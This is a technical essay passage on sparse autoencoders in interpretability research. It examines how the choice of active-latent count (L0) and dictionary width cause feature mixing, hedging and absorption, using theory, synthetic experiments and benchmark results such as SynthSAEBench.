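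BatchTopK largely avoids this problem because it fixes only the average number of active latents per token. A batch of 500 tokens from the two-feature example contains about 500 features in total, and BatchTopK can activate 500 latents across the batch. It can activate two on a token with both features and none on a token with neither, so pure latents reconstruct almost everything. Per-token TopK leaves out a feature on about 100 of these tokens. BatchTopK leaves out features only when a batch contains more than 500, so it omits about six per batch on average. If the strengths vary, the omitted features are also the weakest in the batch, which reduces $m_j$ and weakens the pressure further.

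Because of this difference, the idea of a correct L0 applies less well to TopK than to BatchTopK. An L0 equal to the average number of features can suit nearly every token with BatchTopK, but no single $K$ can do so with TopK unless every token has the same number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and they expect their results to hold for TopK because its design is so similar to BatchTopK. In the synthetic data in *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), every sample has the same number of active features. Real text probably varies much more, so the fixed $k$ of 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope may be too low on some tokens and too high on others.

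### Why the mixing follows the correlation

The theorem appears to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own experiments. According to the proof, latent $i$ should gain a *positive* amount of any feature that TopK sometimes leaves out while latent $i$ is active. That could include independent features and anti-correlated ones that aren't mutually exclusive, since both sometimes occur together. But in their trained SAEs, the mixing was positive for positively correlated features, negative for anti-correlated ones and absent at zero correlation.

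In a remark after the proof, they attribute the negative mixing to the sign of $\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$. This cannot be right. Both features are present in event A with positive strengths, so correlation can change the size of that term but not its sign.

A more likely explanation is the decoder bias, an offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ that the SAEs in the experiments have but the SAE in the proof does not. The TopK design of Gao and colleagues also subtracts an offset before encoding. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not work out how the bias changes the theorem, but the calculation is short.

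Let $b_j$ be the amount of $f_j$ in the bias. When latent $j$ is active, it corrects for the bias and reconstructs feature $j$ exactly. When it is inactive, the reconstruction contains $b_j$ of the feature whether or not the feature is present. The best value of $b_j$ is therefore the average strength of feature $j$ over the inputs where latent $j$ is inactive, counting the strength as zero when the feature is absent.

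The bias changes the effect of tilting latent $i$ towards $f_j$. In event C, where feature $j$ is absent, the reconstruction already contains some of that feature because of the bias, and the tilt adds more. Event C now has a first-order cost that offsets the gain in event A. If $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, the slope becomes

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,\mathbb{P}(j\text{ inactive})\;\operatorname{Cov}(a_i, m_j \mid j\text{ inactive})$$

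where "$j$ inactive" refers to latent $j$. Without a bias, the slope depends on whether feature $j$ is ever missing when latent $i$ is active. With one, it depends on whether feature $j$ is missing *more than usual* at those times. If it is missing less than usual, the covariance is negative and tilting away from $f_j$ lowers the loss. Giving the encoder its own weights does not alter this result, because the first-order change comes entirely from the decoder direction.

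Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran experiments in *Feature Hedging* that allow a direct check. They trained single-latent SAEs on data with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1. The latent mainly learned $f_1$, which was present on 25% of inputs, so $f_2$ never had a latent of its own. Here the slope is $-2$ times the ordinary covariance between the features. The table compares this slope with the slope without a bias, using the probabilities from the experiments.

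| Relation between $f_1$ and $f_2$ | Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ / without it | Both present | Slope without bias | Slope with best bias | Mixing in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 / 0.2 | 5% | −0.10 | 0 | None |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 / 0.1 | 5% | −0.10 | −0.04 | Positive |
| Anti-correlated | 0.1 / 0.2 | 2.5% | −0.05 | +0.04 | Negative |

The slope with a bias has the right sign in all three cases, while the slope without one predicts positive mixing in all three. In the independent case, the trained bias contained $f_2$ at a strength of 0.2, the feature's average strength and the predicted best value. The calculation leaves out the L1 penalty used to train these SAEs. In the positively correlated case, making that penalty 100 times stronger prevented the mixing.

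Chanin and colleagues also tested a hierarchy in which $f_2$ occurred on a fifth of the inputs containing $f_1$ and on no others. Because $f_2$ is always absent when $f_1$ is, the bias has little effect, and the equation from the two-feature case should apply without it. With $P_1 = 0.2$ and $P_{12} = 0.05$, the equation predicts 0.24 units of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$, and they report about 0.25.

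Unlike these single-latent SAEs, the SAEs in the theorem have enough latents but too low an L0. Latent $j$ therefore exists and is active on some inputs, so the covariance covers only the inputs where latent $j$ is inactive, and how the SAE selects latents becomes important.

In a large batch, BatchTopK works much like a fixed threshold, so whether latent $j$ is active depends on its own score and hardly at all on the token's other features. If the two features are independent, feature $j$ is no more likely to be missing when latent $i$ is active, so the slope is close to zero. If they are correlated, the mixing has the same sign as the correlation. This matches the signed mixing in the experiments, which used BatchTopK.

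Per-token TopK limits how many latents can be active on each token, so feature $j$ is more likely to be missing when latent $i$ is active, even if the features are independent. Suppose two independent features of nearly equal strength are each present on half of the inputs, and only one latent can be active. The slope is then −0.25 without a bias and −0.08 with the best bias. The best bias removes only about two-thirds of the pressure to mix features, so TopK SAEs should still show some positive mixing at zero correlation.

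The decoder bias and BatchTopK selection together can therefore explain the signs of the mixing in the experiments, although neither is part of the theorem. Repeating the experiments with the decoder bias fixed at zero would test this explanation. If it is right, both independent and moderately anti-correlated features should then mix positively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report this test.

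### When L0 is too high

The pressure described by the theorems disappears once no token has more than $K$ features, because pure latents can then reconstruct every token exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso have no theorem for the mixing they find when L0 is too high. They suggest that a high L0 creates no equivalent pressure away from the correct features, which would explain why lowering L0 during training repaired their SAEs while raising it did not.

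A small example, which is not in their paper, shows how mixing can arise without any such pressure. Suppose that no token has more than $s$ features and the SAE can use $s + 1$ latents. Take a dictionary of pure latents and replace $f_1$ and $f_2$ with $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2 - \delta f_1$, where $\delta$ is any number between 0 and 1. These two latents can still produce $f_1$ on its own:

$$f_1 = \frac{(f_1 - \delta f_2) + \delta\,(f_2 - \delta f_1)}{1 - \delta^2}$$

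They can produce $f_2$ in the same way. A token with only one of the two features now needs both latents, one more than before, but the SAE has one to spare. A token with both features still needs two. The error is zero for every value of $\delta$, so the loss does not favor the pure latents. If $K$ falls to $s$, a token that has $s$ features but only one of this pair would need $s+1$ latents, so the pure dictionary is better again.

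When L0 is too low, the loss therefore decreases as the latents move away from the correct features. When L0 is too high, many incorrect solutions can have the same loss as the correct one, and details such as the initial weights determine which of them training reaches. A high L0 need not damage every latent. In the example, it alters only two and leaves the others pure. The two altered directions overlap, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove in a separate theorem that mixing a shared feature into several latents increases decoder overlap.

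The SAE in the two main theorems could not represent this example if its activations had to be non-negative. With tied weights, each latent's activation has to equal the input's projection onto that latent's direction, which would give the wrong amounts of $f_1 - \delta f_2$ and $f_2 - \delta f_1$. The trained SAEs have separate encoder weights and can learn the right amounts, so a theorem about too high an L0 would need a less restricted SAE.

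TopK and BatchTopK do not penalise the use of a spare latent, so they do not break the tie. The original JumpReLU penalty would favour the pure dictionary, which uses fewer active latents. The quadratic penalty in Gemma Scope 2 would do the opposite if its target were above the true L0.

### What uniqueness theorems add

Donoho and Elad (2003) proved a related result in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. They showed that for a known dictionary, a sufficiently sparse representation is unique, and that it must be sparser to guarantee this when the dictionary's directions overlap more. Barez and colleagues think high overlap is probably unavoidable in language models, in which case different sparse combinations of the same directions can produce the same activation.

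An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that only one set of directions, apart from order and scale, can reproduce the data with $k$ active entries per example, provided that the data are suitable and no two different $k$-sparse combinations of those directions give the same output. Song and colleagues apply this result to TopK SAEs that reconstruct their data perfectly, which no real SAE does. The theorem guarantees uniqueness from a set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples, where $m$ is the width, or about $10^{200}$ for 16,384 latents and $k = 32$. Far fewer may be enough in practice. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the nearly linear encoder of an ordinary SAE may be too simple to find the right sparse combination even when the dictionary is known.

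These guarantees also take $k$ as given. In the worked example, the dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_2$ needs up to two active latents to reconstruct any input, while the dictionary of $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$ needs only one. A theorem that compares only dictionaries with the same $k$ therefore cannot be used to choose between them.

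## Small synthetic models with known features

Experiments on synthetic data can show where the latents end up after training, which the theorems do not establish. To build each input, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso randomly choose which features are present, multiply each one's direction by a strength close to 1, and add the results. They train the SAE on 15 million of these sums without giving it the features themselves.

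### Five features

Their smallest model has five perpendicular features. On average, two are present in each input, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, $f_0$, is correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovers all five.

They then started an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. A batch of 1,024 inputs contains about 2,048 active features, but an L0 of 1.8 allows only 1,843 active latents, so the SAE has to leave out about one active feature in ten. During training, the latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a positive amount of $f_0$ when the correlation was 0.4 and a negative amount when it was −0.4. Since training began at the correct solution, a failure to find it cannot explain the mixing.

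In the first of two sweeps testing what affects the amount of mixing, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept L0 at 1.8 and varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5. They measured mixing as the average cosine similarity between $f_0$ and the four other latents. It rose with the correlation and was zero when the correlation was zero. So when the features are uncorrelated, an L0 of 1.8, though too low, makes the reconstruction worse but leaves the directions intact.

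The second sweep held the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and varied L0 from 1.7 to 2.0. The mixing grew steadily as L0 fell. Below 1.7, the latents resembled the features too little for the mixing to be measured sensibly. This model can therefore tolerate a shortfall of at most 15%, although its features are present unusually often, on 40% of inputs on average.

Perpendicular features are an easy case, so another experiment let the five directions overlap slightly, as they would in superposition. At an L0 of 1.8, the SAE broke down too far to be informative, so the experiment used 1.9. The results were noisier, but the mixing still had the same sign as the correlation.

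### Fifty features

The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in a 100-dimensional space, and its SAE has 50 latents. A randomly generated correlation matrix links each feature to many others. Feature frequency declines linearly from 34.5% of inputs for the most common feature to 5% for the rarest.

These probabilities add up to about 9.9 features per input, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a true L0 of 11. For the 25 most frequent features, the stated probabilities add up to 6.8, but the reported value is 7.6. They don't explain why both reported values are about 11% above the sums. One of the paper's error figures, discussed below, suggests that 11 is right and the stated probabilities are slightly too low.

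An SAE trained at an L0 of 11, the true value for the data, learned all 50 features. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of several features, and the latents for the most frequent features were affected most. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many latents still matched a single feature. The results were worse at 5 than at 18 even though 5 is closer to 11, so distance from the true value does not explain the difference.

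The asymmetry fits the theory, in which mixing features lowers the loss when L0 is too low but merely does not raise it when L0 is too high. Almost every feature in this model is correlated with many others, so a low L0 affects every latent. Having many correct latents is less helpful than it sounds for someone using an SAE on a language model, though, because the user cannot easily tell which latents are correct.

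### What the sparsity–reconstruction curve rewards

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the fifty-feature model to test the usual way of ranking SAEs, by their reconstruction error at a given L0. They took the correct SAE, trained at an L0 of 11, limited it to 5 without retraining, and compared it with the SAE trained at 5. On 100,000 new samples, the correct SAE had an error of 4.88, and the mixed SAE, in which every latent is wrong, had an error of 2.73. Ranking by reconstruction error would therefore favor the mixed SAE.

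The figure of 4.88 is close to the result of a simple calculation. Because the features are perpendicular, each one left out adds the square of its strength to the error. With 11 features present and 5 active latents on average, BatchTopK leaves out the six weakest. If the strengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the squared strengths of those six average about 0.80, for a total error of 4.8. If the true L0 were 9.9 instead of 11, the error would be only 3.8.

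Most of the mixed SAE's advantage comes from its directions, but part of it comes from the decoder bias. The correct dictionary's bias was trained for an L0 of 11, where the best bias is zero. At an L0 of 5, a bias that adds a little of each feature would reduce the error. By the reasoning in the previous section, refitting the bias would lower the correct dictionary's error to roughly 4.0, still well above the mixed SAE's 2.73.

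The gap is wider at lower L0 values. SAEs trained at an L0 of 1 or 2 explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary at the same L0, though their latents barely resembled the features. A new training method that kept latents pure in this range would have a worse sparsity-reconstruction curve than an ordinary SAE, and researchers who relied on the curve would report the method as a failure. This could put Matryoshka SAEs at a disadvantage, because their reconstructions are slightly less accurate.

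The criticism applies only when L0 is below the true value and the features are correlated. At or above the true L0, the correct dictionary's error is close to zero, so no mixed dictionary can have a much lower error. For a language model, nobody knows whether a true L0 exists or, if it does, whether a comparison is being made above or below it. A lower error curve is therefore only weak evidence that the features are better or worse.

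The curve of reconstruction error against L0 is still good evidence about reconstruction, which matters to someone who replaces a model's activations with the SAE's output. A large error at a high L0 is also a warning sign, because a dictionary that contained all the features should reconstruct better. The curve can also reveal faults unrelated to the feature directions, provided that a further test distinguishes them from faults in the directions.

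Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran such a test on synthetic data, comparing an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE that each used about four active latents per input. He fixed the decoder directions and the choice of active latents, then adjusted only the activations to minimise the error. The L1 SAE's error fell by 91% and its activations rose by an average of 22.5%, so shrinkage had caused most of the error. The TopK SAE's error fell by 65%, with almost no average change in its activations. Even without shrinkage, better reconstruction need not mean better features. Applying these reductions to the average errors Bal gives for these settings would leave the L1 SAE with a lower error than the TopK SAE, even though the L1 SAE had recovered 77% of the features and the TopK SAE had recovered all of them.

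### Changing L0 during training

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the fifty-feature model to test whether correcting the L0 can repair an SAE that has learned mixtures because its L0 was wrong. They started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved each linearly to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, and kept it there for the rest of training. The SAE that started at 20 recovered the features, while the one that started at 2 recovered them only in part.

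The theory predicts the first result, because mixtures that do not raise the error at a high L0 do raise it once the spare latents are gone. The theorems do not cover the second result, which suggests that an SAE trained at a low L0 settles into a distant local minimum that it cannot leave when the limit rises. If the same holds for language models, a very sparse SAE may keep much of its original mixing even after further training at a higher L0.

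Because of this asymmetry, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's automatic procedure for adjusting L0 starts high and lowers L0 while monitoring how much the decoder directions overlap. It is designed to avoid going below the correct value, even briefly. The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on real language models.

### JumpReLU and the strength of the penalty

Because JumpReLU does not fix L0 in advance, it can show whether training reaches the true value unaided. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs on the fifty-feature data with a range of penalty coefficients, using a version of the method from Anthropic. Its penalty on latent $i$ is

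$$\lambda\,\tanh\big(c\,|a_i|\,\lVert d_i\rVert\big)$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $c$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. With $c = 4$, the value they used on language models, an activation of 1 along a direction of length 1 costs $0.999\lambda$ and an activation of 2 costs almost exactly $\lambda$. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active latents.

L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of $\lambda$ instead of falling smoothly as $\lambda$ rose. In this design, a researcher who did not know the true L0 could have found it by looking for this plateau.

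The way the data were built probably explains much of this. When a pure latent fires for a feature of strength 1, it lowers the squared error by 1 and adds a penalty of about $\lambda$. A latent that fires when its feature is absent adds about the same penalty without lowering the error, so any moderate $\lambda$ discourages the second kind of firing but not the first. Only about one feature in a thousand has a strength below 0.54. Leaving out a feature of that strength adds about $0.54^2 \approx 0.29$ to the squared error, so by this estimate L0 should hardly change until $\lambda$ reaches about 0.3.

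That argument holds only if there is a gap in strength between features that are clearly present and features that are absent. If a language model represents some concepts weakly on many tokens, with strengths that range continuously down to zero, each increase in $\lambda$ would remove a few more of them and there would be no plateau. The argument also assumes that the SAE cannot lower the penalty by learning latents that each stand for several features.

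### Invented combinations and duplicates

*Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* (Till, 2024) gives an early argument for why an SAE might invent such features. It describes a model with three features, of which $f_1$ and $f_2$ are common and often occur together, while $f_3$ is rare. An SAE with three latents could learn one for each feature. It could also leave out $f_3$ and learn one latent for $f_1$ alone, one for $f_2$ alone and one for the two together. The second dictionary needs only one active latent, instead of two, when $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together.

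With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent and features of strength 1, the combined latent lowers the loss by $\lambda$ each time $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together, while a latent for $f_3$ lowers it by $1 - \lambda$ each time $f_3$ occurs. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the combined latent lowers the loss more when the pair is more than nine times as common as $f_3$. Till had the L1 penalty in mind, under which the combined latent's reduction is smaller, about $0.59\lambda$ ignoring shrinkage, because it must be more active than either of the latents it replaces.

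For the second dictionary to work, the separate latents must stay inactive when both features are present. The encoder can do this with negative weights. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular, one latent can respond to $f_1 - f_2$, another to $f_2 - f_1$, and the third to $f_1 + f_2$ with an offset that cancels the response to either feature alone. One reply to Till's post gave essentially this construction. Another described a small trained SAE that had learned none of the underlying features individually, which its author presented as a proof of concept that gave little evidence about larger models. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* followed up the argument in March 2024.

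A wider dictionary has room for $f_3$, but Till doubts that this solves the problem. If the strengths of $f_1$ and $f_2$ vary, the SAE may use its extra latents for combinations of the two in different proportions. He suggests this as an explanation for feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found separate latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, and these divided further in wider dictionaries. They suggested that the model's features might be just as fine-grained. On Till's account, the model may have one feature for "the" and others for the subject matter, and the SAE combines them so that fewer latents are active.

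*Broken Latents*, from December 2024, extended these synthetic experiments to SAEs with more latents than there are features. Some of the extra latents represent combinations of features, so data with a "red" feature and a "triangle" feature also yield a "red triangle" latent. Others duplicate an existing latent or stop firing. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, from October 2024, links one kind of combination, absorption, to sparsity. It reports that absorption occurs when features appear together, and that if they appear together only some of the time, whether it occurs depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty.

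This limits how far the fifty-feature result generalizes. That SAE had exactly one latent for each feature, so an invented combination would have had to replace a correct latent. A JumpReLU SAE with extra latents could use combinations to reconstruct the same data from fewer than 11 active latents, and the plateau at the true L0 could shift or disappear. Till saw no reason to expect a penalty strength that keeps an SAE sparse while avoiding combinations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results show that such a strength can exist when the SAE has the right width, but nobody can check whether the width is right for a language model.

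A reply to Till argued that splitting a concept too finely is the less serious problem, because researchers can still trace how a model uses a concept that is spread across several latents. Till replied that common combinations may crowd out rare features altogether. He proposed penalising the cosine similarity between decoder directions, since latents that share a feature also share part of their direction. One reader tried this on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 at an L0 of about 17 to 0.828 at an L0 of about 18. Both sparsity and reconstruction were therefore slightly worse, but these measures don't show whether the latents improved.

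### An independent experiment with too many active latents

Bal's experiment is the closest thing to an outside check, although it differs from the fifty-feature design in several ways. He first trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress 32 independent features into 8 numbers. The network dropped the ten least important features and stored the other 22 in superposition, so their directions were learned rather than chosen by hand. He then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the 8 numbers, using three random seeds for each $k$. He counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was at least 0.90.

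| Active latents ($k$) | Reconstruction error | Stored features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Reconstruction improves down the table while recovery falls sharply. Each feature is present on 5% of inputs, so an average input contains 1.1 of the 22 stored features, and only about 0.4% of inputs contain more than four. Even the sparsest SAE is well above the true L0 of 1.1, and its $k$ is close to the largest number of features that ever occur together, which is the value that per-token TopK needs. At $k = 9$ and $k = 13$ the SAE can use more latents than the activation has dimensions, so the limit hardly constrains it. The table supports the claim that too high an L0 harms recovery, but it includes no SAE below the true L0, so it can't show whether too low an L0 also does.

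The steep decline in the table may not be typical. When Bal retrained the SAEs with stricter controls on numerical reproducibility, the one with $k = 13$ recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%, compared with 11% in the original runs. He attributes the change to training reaching different weights. The SAE with $k = 4$ recovered all 22 both times. A high $k$ evidently makes the outcome less predictable, as one would expect if many dictionaries reconstruct the data about equally well.

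The retrained SAEs also show that judging recovery by decoder directions can overstate it. At $k = 4$, two of the 22 features counted as recovered were matched to a latent that never fired when the feature was present, even though the absolute cosine similarity was above 0.999. The toy network had stored each of these features in the opposite direction to another feature. A single latent lay along the shared line and fired for only one of the two, but the comparison ignored sign and counted it as a match for both. This cannot happen in the fifty-feature model, where all the directions are perpendicular, but superposition in a language model could produce similar cases.

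### From hand-built data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that if SAEs fail in the simplest possible setting, there is no reason to expect them to do better with superposition and other complications. This is a sound argument that mixing can happen. They repeated the larger experiment with the 50 features placed in 40 dimensions, so that the directions had to overlap. Across five seeds, the overlap between latents was still lowest near the true L0.

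The fifty-feature model is less convincing as evidence of how much mixing to expect, because real SAEs may mix features less. Its average feature is present on about 22% of inputs, whereas the average latent in an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32 fires on only 0.2% of tokens. Two rare concepts that are only loosely related will seldom occur together, so most pairs should mix very little. Closely related ones, such as "country" and "North America", could still mix heavily. The model's random correlation matrix also spreads relationships evenly over all the features, which may exaggerate how many latents a low L0 affects.

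All of these models also assume that each feature is a direction and that features combine by addition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they did not test non-linear features, such as concepts arranged in a circle, which other researchers have found in language models. They also did not study how different kinds of correlation affect the mixing.

Success on synthetic data may not carry over to real models. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* reproduced an early experiment by the AI safety company Conjecture, in which a sparse dictionary recovered known features from simulated data. The original researchers had struggled to get the same method to work on real models. More generally, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether an SAE has recovered anything meaningful when the true features are unknown.

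A more basic difficulty is whether the true L0 would be a property of the model or of the data. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features* starts from the view that a model's features should be recognisable from its weights, without access to the full dataset, and questions whether SAE features meet that standard. The distinction between model and data arises for language models but not for synthetic data, where a single process defines both the features and how often they occur. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the correct L0 to depend on the text used to train the SAE, so the same model could have one correct value for computer code and another for conversation.

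## Larger synthetic data with hierarchy and too-narrow dictionaries

In the fifty-feature model, the SAE had one latent for every feature, so only its L0 could be wrong. SAEs for language models almost certainly also have too few latents, because even extremely wide ones seem to miss features. Text is also full of hierarchies; for example, anything that is a dog is also an animal. Both facts affect the search for a best L0, because they change how many of an input's features an SAE can represent separately.

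### Hedging in a narrow dictionary

Hedging in a narrow SAE comes from features that have no latent of their own, like $f_2$ in the single-latent experiments. Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss for every blend of two features in a hierarchy, where $f_2$ occurs only with $f_1$. When $f_1$ occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with $f_2$ on 10%, the equation from the two-feature case gives the lowest loss at 0.30 units of $f_2$ per unit of $f_1$. Swapping the two probabilities raises this to 0.85. Adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum, so a stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent hedging in a hierarchy.

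A wider dictionary can prevent hedging but may cause absorption instead. An SAE with room for an "animal" latent but not a "dog" latent will hedge by mixing some of the "dog" direction into the "animal" latent. If it gains a "dog" latent, it can use one fewer active latent by including the "animal" direction in the "dog" latent and leaving the "animal" latent off whenever there is a dog, which is absorption. Chanin and colleagues therefore attribute hedging to the reconstruction error and absorption to the pressure for sparsity. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but its smallest groups of latents are narrow dictionaries, so it increases hedging.

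To measure hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their directions should shift as the new latents take over features that the old ones had mixed in. They projected the difference between the two versions of the old latents onto the new latents' directions, then subtracted the result for 64 random directions. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they found far more hedging in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, but some remained at 65,536.

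L0 had only a minor effect by comparison, although very sparse BatchTopK SAEs hedged more. The test may understate the effect of L0, because a low L0 also mixes features that already have their own latents. Adding 64 latents to a dictionary of 8,192 does not let more latents be active at once, so the old directions would probably move little.

### Twenty-five latents for fifty features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the two shortages together by training BatchTopK SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, at L0 values from 1 to 20. They expected the SAE to learn the 25 most common features, because common features contribute more to the reconstruction error. An average input contains 11 features, of which 7.6 are among these 25. The latents did come closest to single features near an L0 of 7.6, where decoder overlap was also lowest.

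Even at that L0, the latents contained parts of the other 25 features. On average, 3.4 of the features active in an input have no latent of their own, and changing L0 does not add latents. The best L0 for a narrow SAE can therefore minimise mixing but not eliminate it.

If $p_i$ is the probability that the $i$-th most common feature is present, the same reasoning gives the best L0 for a width of $w$:

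$$\text{L0}^\star(w) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{w} p_i$$

This assumes that the features have similar strengths, since an SAE could learn a rare but strong feature before a common but weak one. The best L0 rises with width, but less than proportionally, because each added feature is rarer than the last. Gemma Scope 2 uses the same L0 targets for several widths. If the best L0 rises with width in language models too, a target of 50 is a tighter limit for an SAE with a million latents than for one with 16,000.

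### A benchmark with 16,384 features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) introduced a much larger synthetic dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Because there are more features than dimensions, the feature directions must overlap. On average, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

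The average input contains 34 features, so the average feature is present on 0.2% of inputs, a much more realistic rate than in the fifty-feature model. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a general feature at the top and three levels of increasingly specific features below it, and each feature above the bottom level has four branches. A specific feature can be present only if the feature above it is, and two branches of the same feature can't occur together. Weak random correlations link features across the dataset.

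The researchers trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, deliberately too few, at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five seeds per value. They compared L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with a matching pursuit SAE, which picks its active latents one at a time. For the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, an automatic controller adjusted the penalty during training to reach the target L0.

Several measures compare the latents with the known features. *Direction match* pairs each latent with a different feature so as to make the total absolute cosine similarity as large as possible, and then averages over the pairs. The other measures treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction. *Precision* is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present, and *recall* is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them:

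$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Each of these three detection scores is averaged over latents. *Explained variance* measures only reconstruction and is 1 when the SAE reproduces every activation exactly.

### Precision against recall

In the benchmark, recall rose with L0 while precision fell, because a higher L0 makes latents fire more often, so they miss fewer features but produce more false alarms. According to Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* documentation, about 25 of the 4,096 most common features are active per input. Part of the trend is therefore arithmetic, since L0 limits the scores of an SAE with one latent for each of those 4,096 features, however well it chooses which latents to activate.

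| L0 | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 34 | 100% | 74% | 0.85 |
| 45 | 100% | 56% | 0.71 |

These limits pool the firings of all latents, but the benchmark averages over latents, which gives rare features as much weight as common ones. The limits are therefore only a guide to the benchmark's scores. Still, they imply that F1 should peak near an L0 of 25 for any encoder that activates the right latents, so a peak there is weak evidence that the latents' *directions* are best at that L0.

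### Where the scores peak

Decode Research gives exact averages for L0 values of 20 and 25:

| Design | F1 at 20 | F1 at 25 | Direction match at 20 | Direction match at 25 | Explained variance at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 | 0.779 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.792 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
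| Matching pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 | 0.835 |

F1 does not peak at the true L0 of 34. Matryoshka SAEs have the highest peak, about 0.88, at an L0 of 25. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and L1 SAEs already score worse at 25 than at 20, by much more than the variation between seeds. Matching pursuit scores about the same at both.

BatchTopK's F1 drops between 20 and 25 active latents even though the highest possible F1 rises. If we treat the average F1 as a pooled score, both BatchTopK SAEs activate about 18 correct latents per input, so nearly all of the five extra latents are incorrect. By the same rough calculation, about half of the Matryoshka SAE's extra latents are correct.

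Direction match behaves differently, rising in all five designs as L0 goes from 20 to 25, though only slightly for BatchTopK. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same data to train 35 SAEs, covering the five designs at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. In most designs, F1 fell beyond a clear best L0, while direction match stayed high at high L0. The two measures did not always peak at the same L0.

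*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* extends the comparison to $k = 100$, about three times the true L0. On the benchmark, all four designs matched the true directions better at $k = 100$ than at $k = 20$, with TopK improving from 0.644 to 0.825. These tests used different training settings and a looser measure that lets several features match the same latent. BatchTopK scored only 0.322 at $k = 20$, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table, but the trend is the same.

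These results are hard to reconcile with the fifty-feature model, where raising L0 from 11 to 18 made many of the learned directions inaccurate. The narrow width may explain the difference. When an SAE has a latent for every feature, spare active latents allow many incorrect dictionaries to reconstruct the data equally well. A narrow SAE always has some reconstruction error left to reduce, so one dictionary can still have a lower loss than another at a high L0. If so, someone who needs accurate directions could reasonably choose a higher L0 than someone who needs latents to detect features.

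### Counting features in a hierarchy

Decode Research attributes the better scores of some designs at an L0 of 20 to absorption. The number of latents an input needs depends on how the dictionary divides up the hierarchy. For an input that mentions a golden retriever, a dictionary with separate latents for "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever" uses all three, while one with room only for "animal" uses one. A dictionary with absorption may also use one, a "golden retriever" latent whose direction includes the two general concepts.

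The benchmark counts every level separately, so an input that reaches the bottom of a tree has four active features from that tree. The trees contain 128 features at the top level, then 512, 2,048 and 8,192. The 4,096 most common features include all of the top three levels but only 1,408 features from the bottom. A dictionary of these features would therefore usually need three latents for a path to the bottom, while a dictionary with complete absorption would need one. The same data can thus have an L0 of 34 when we count all features and about 25 when we count only those the SAE has room for, and F1 can peak at a still lower L0 when the SAE merges levels.

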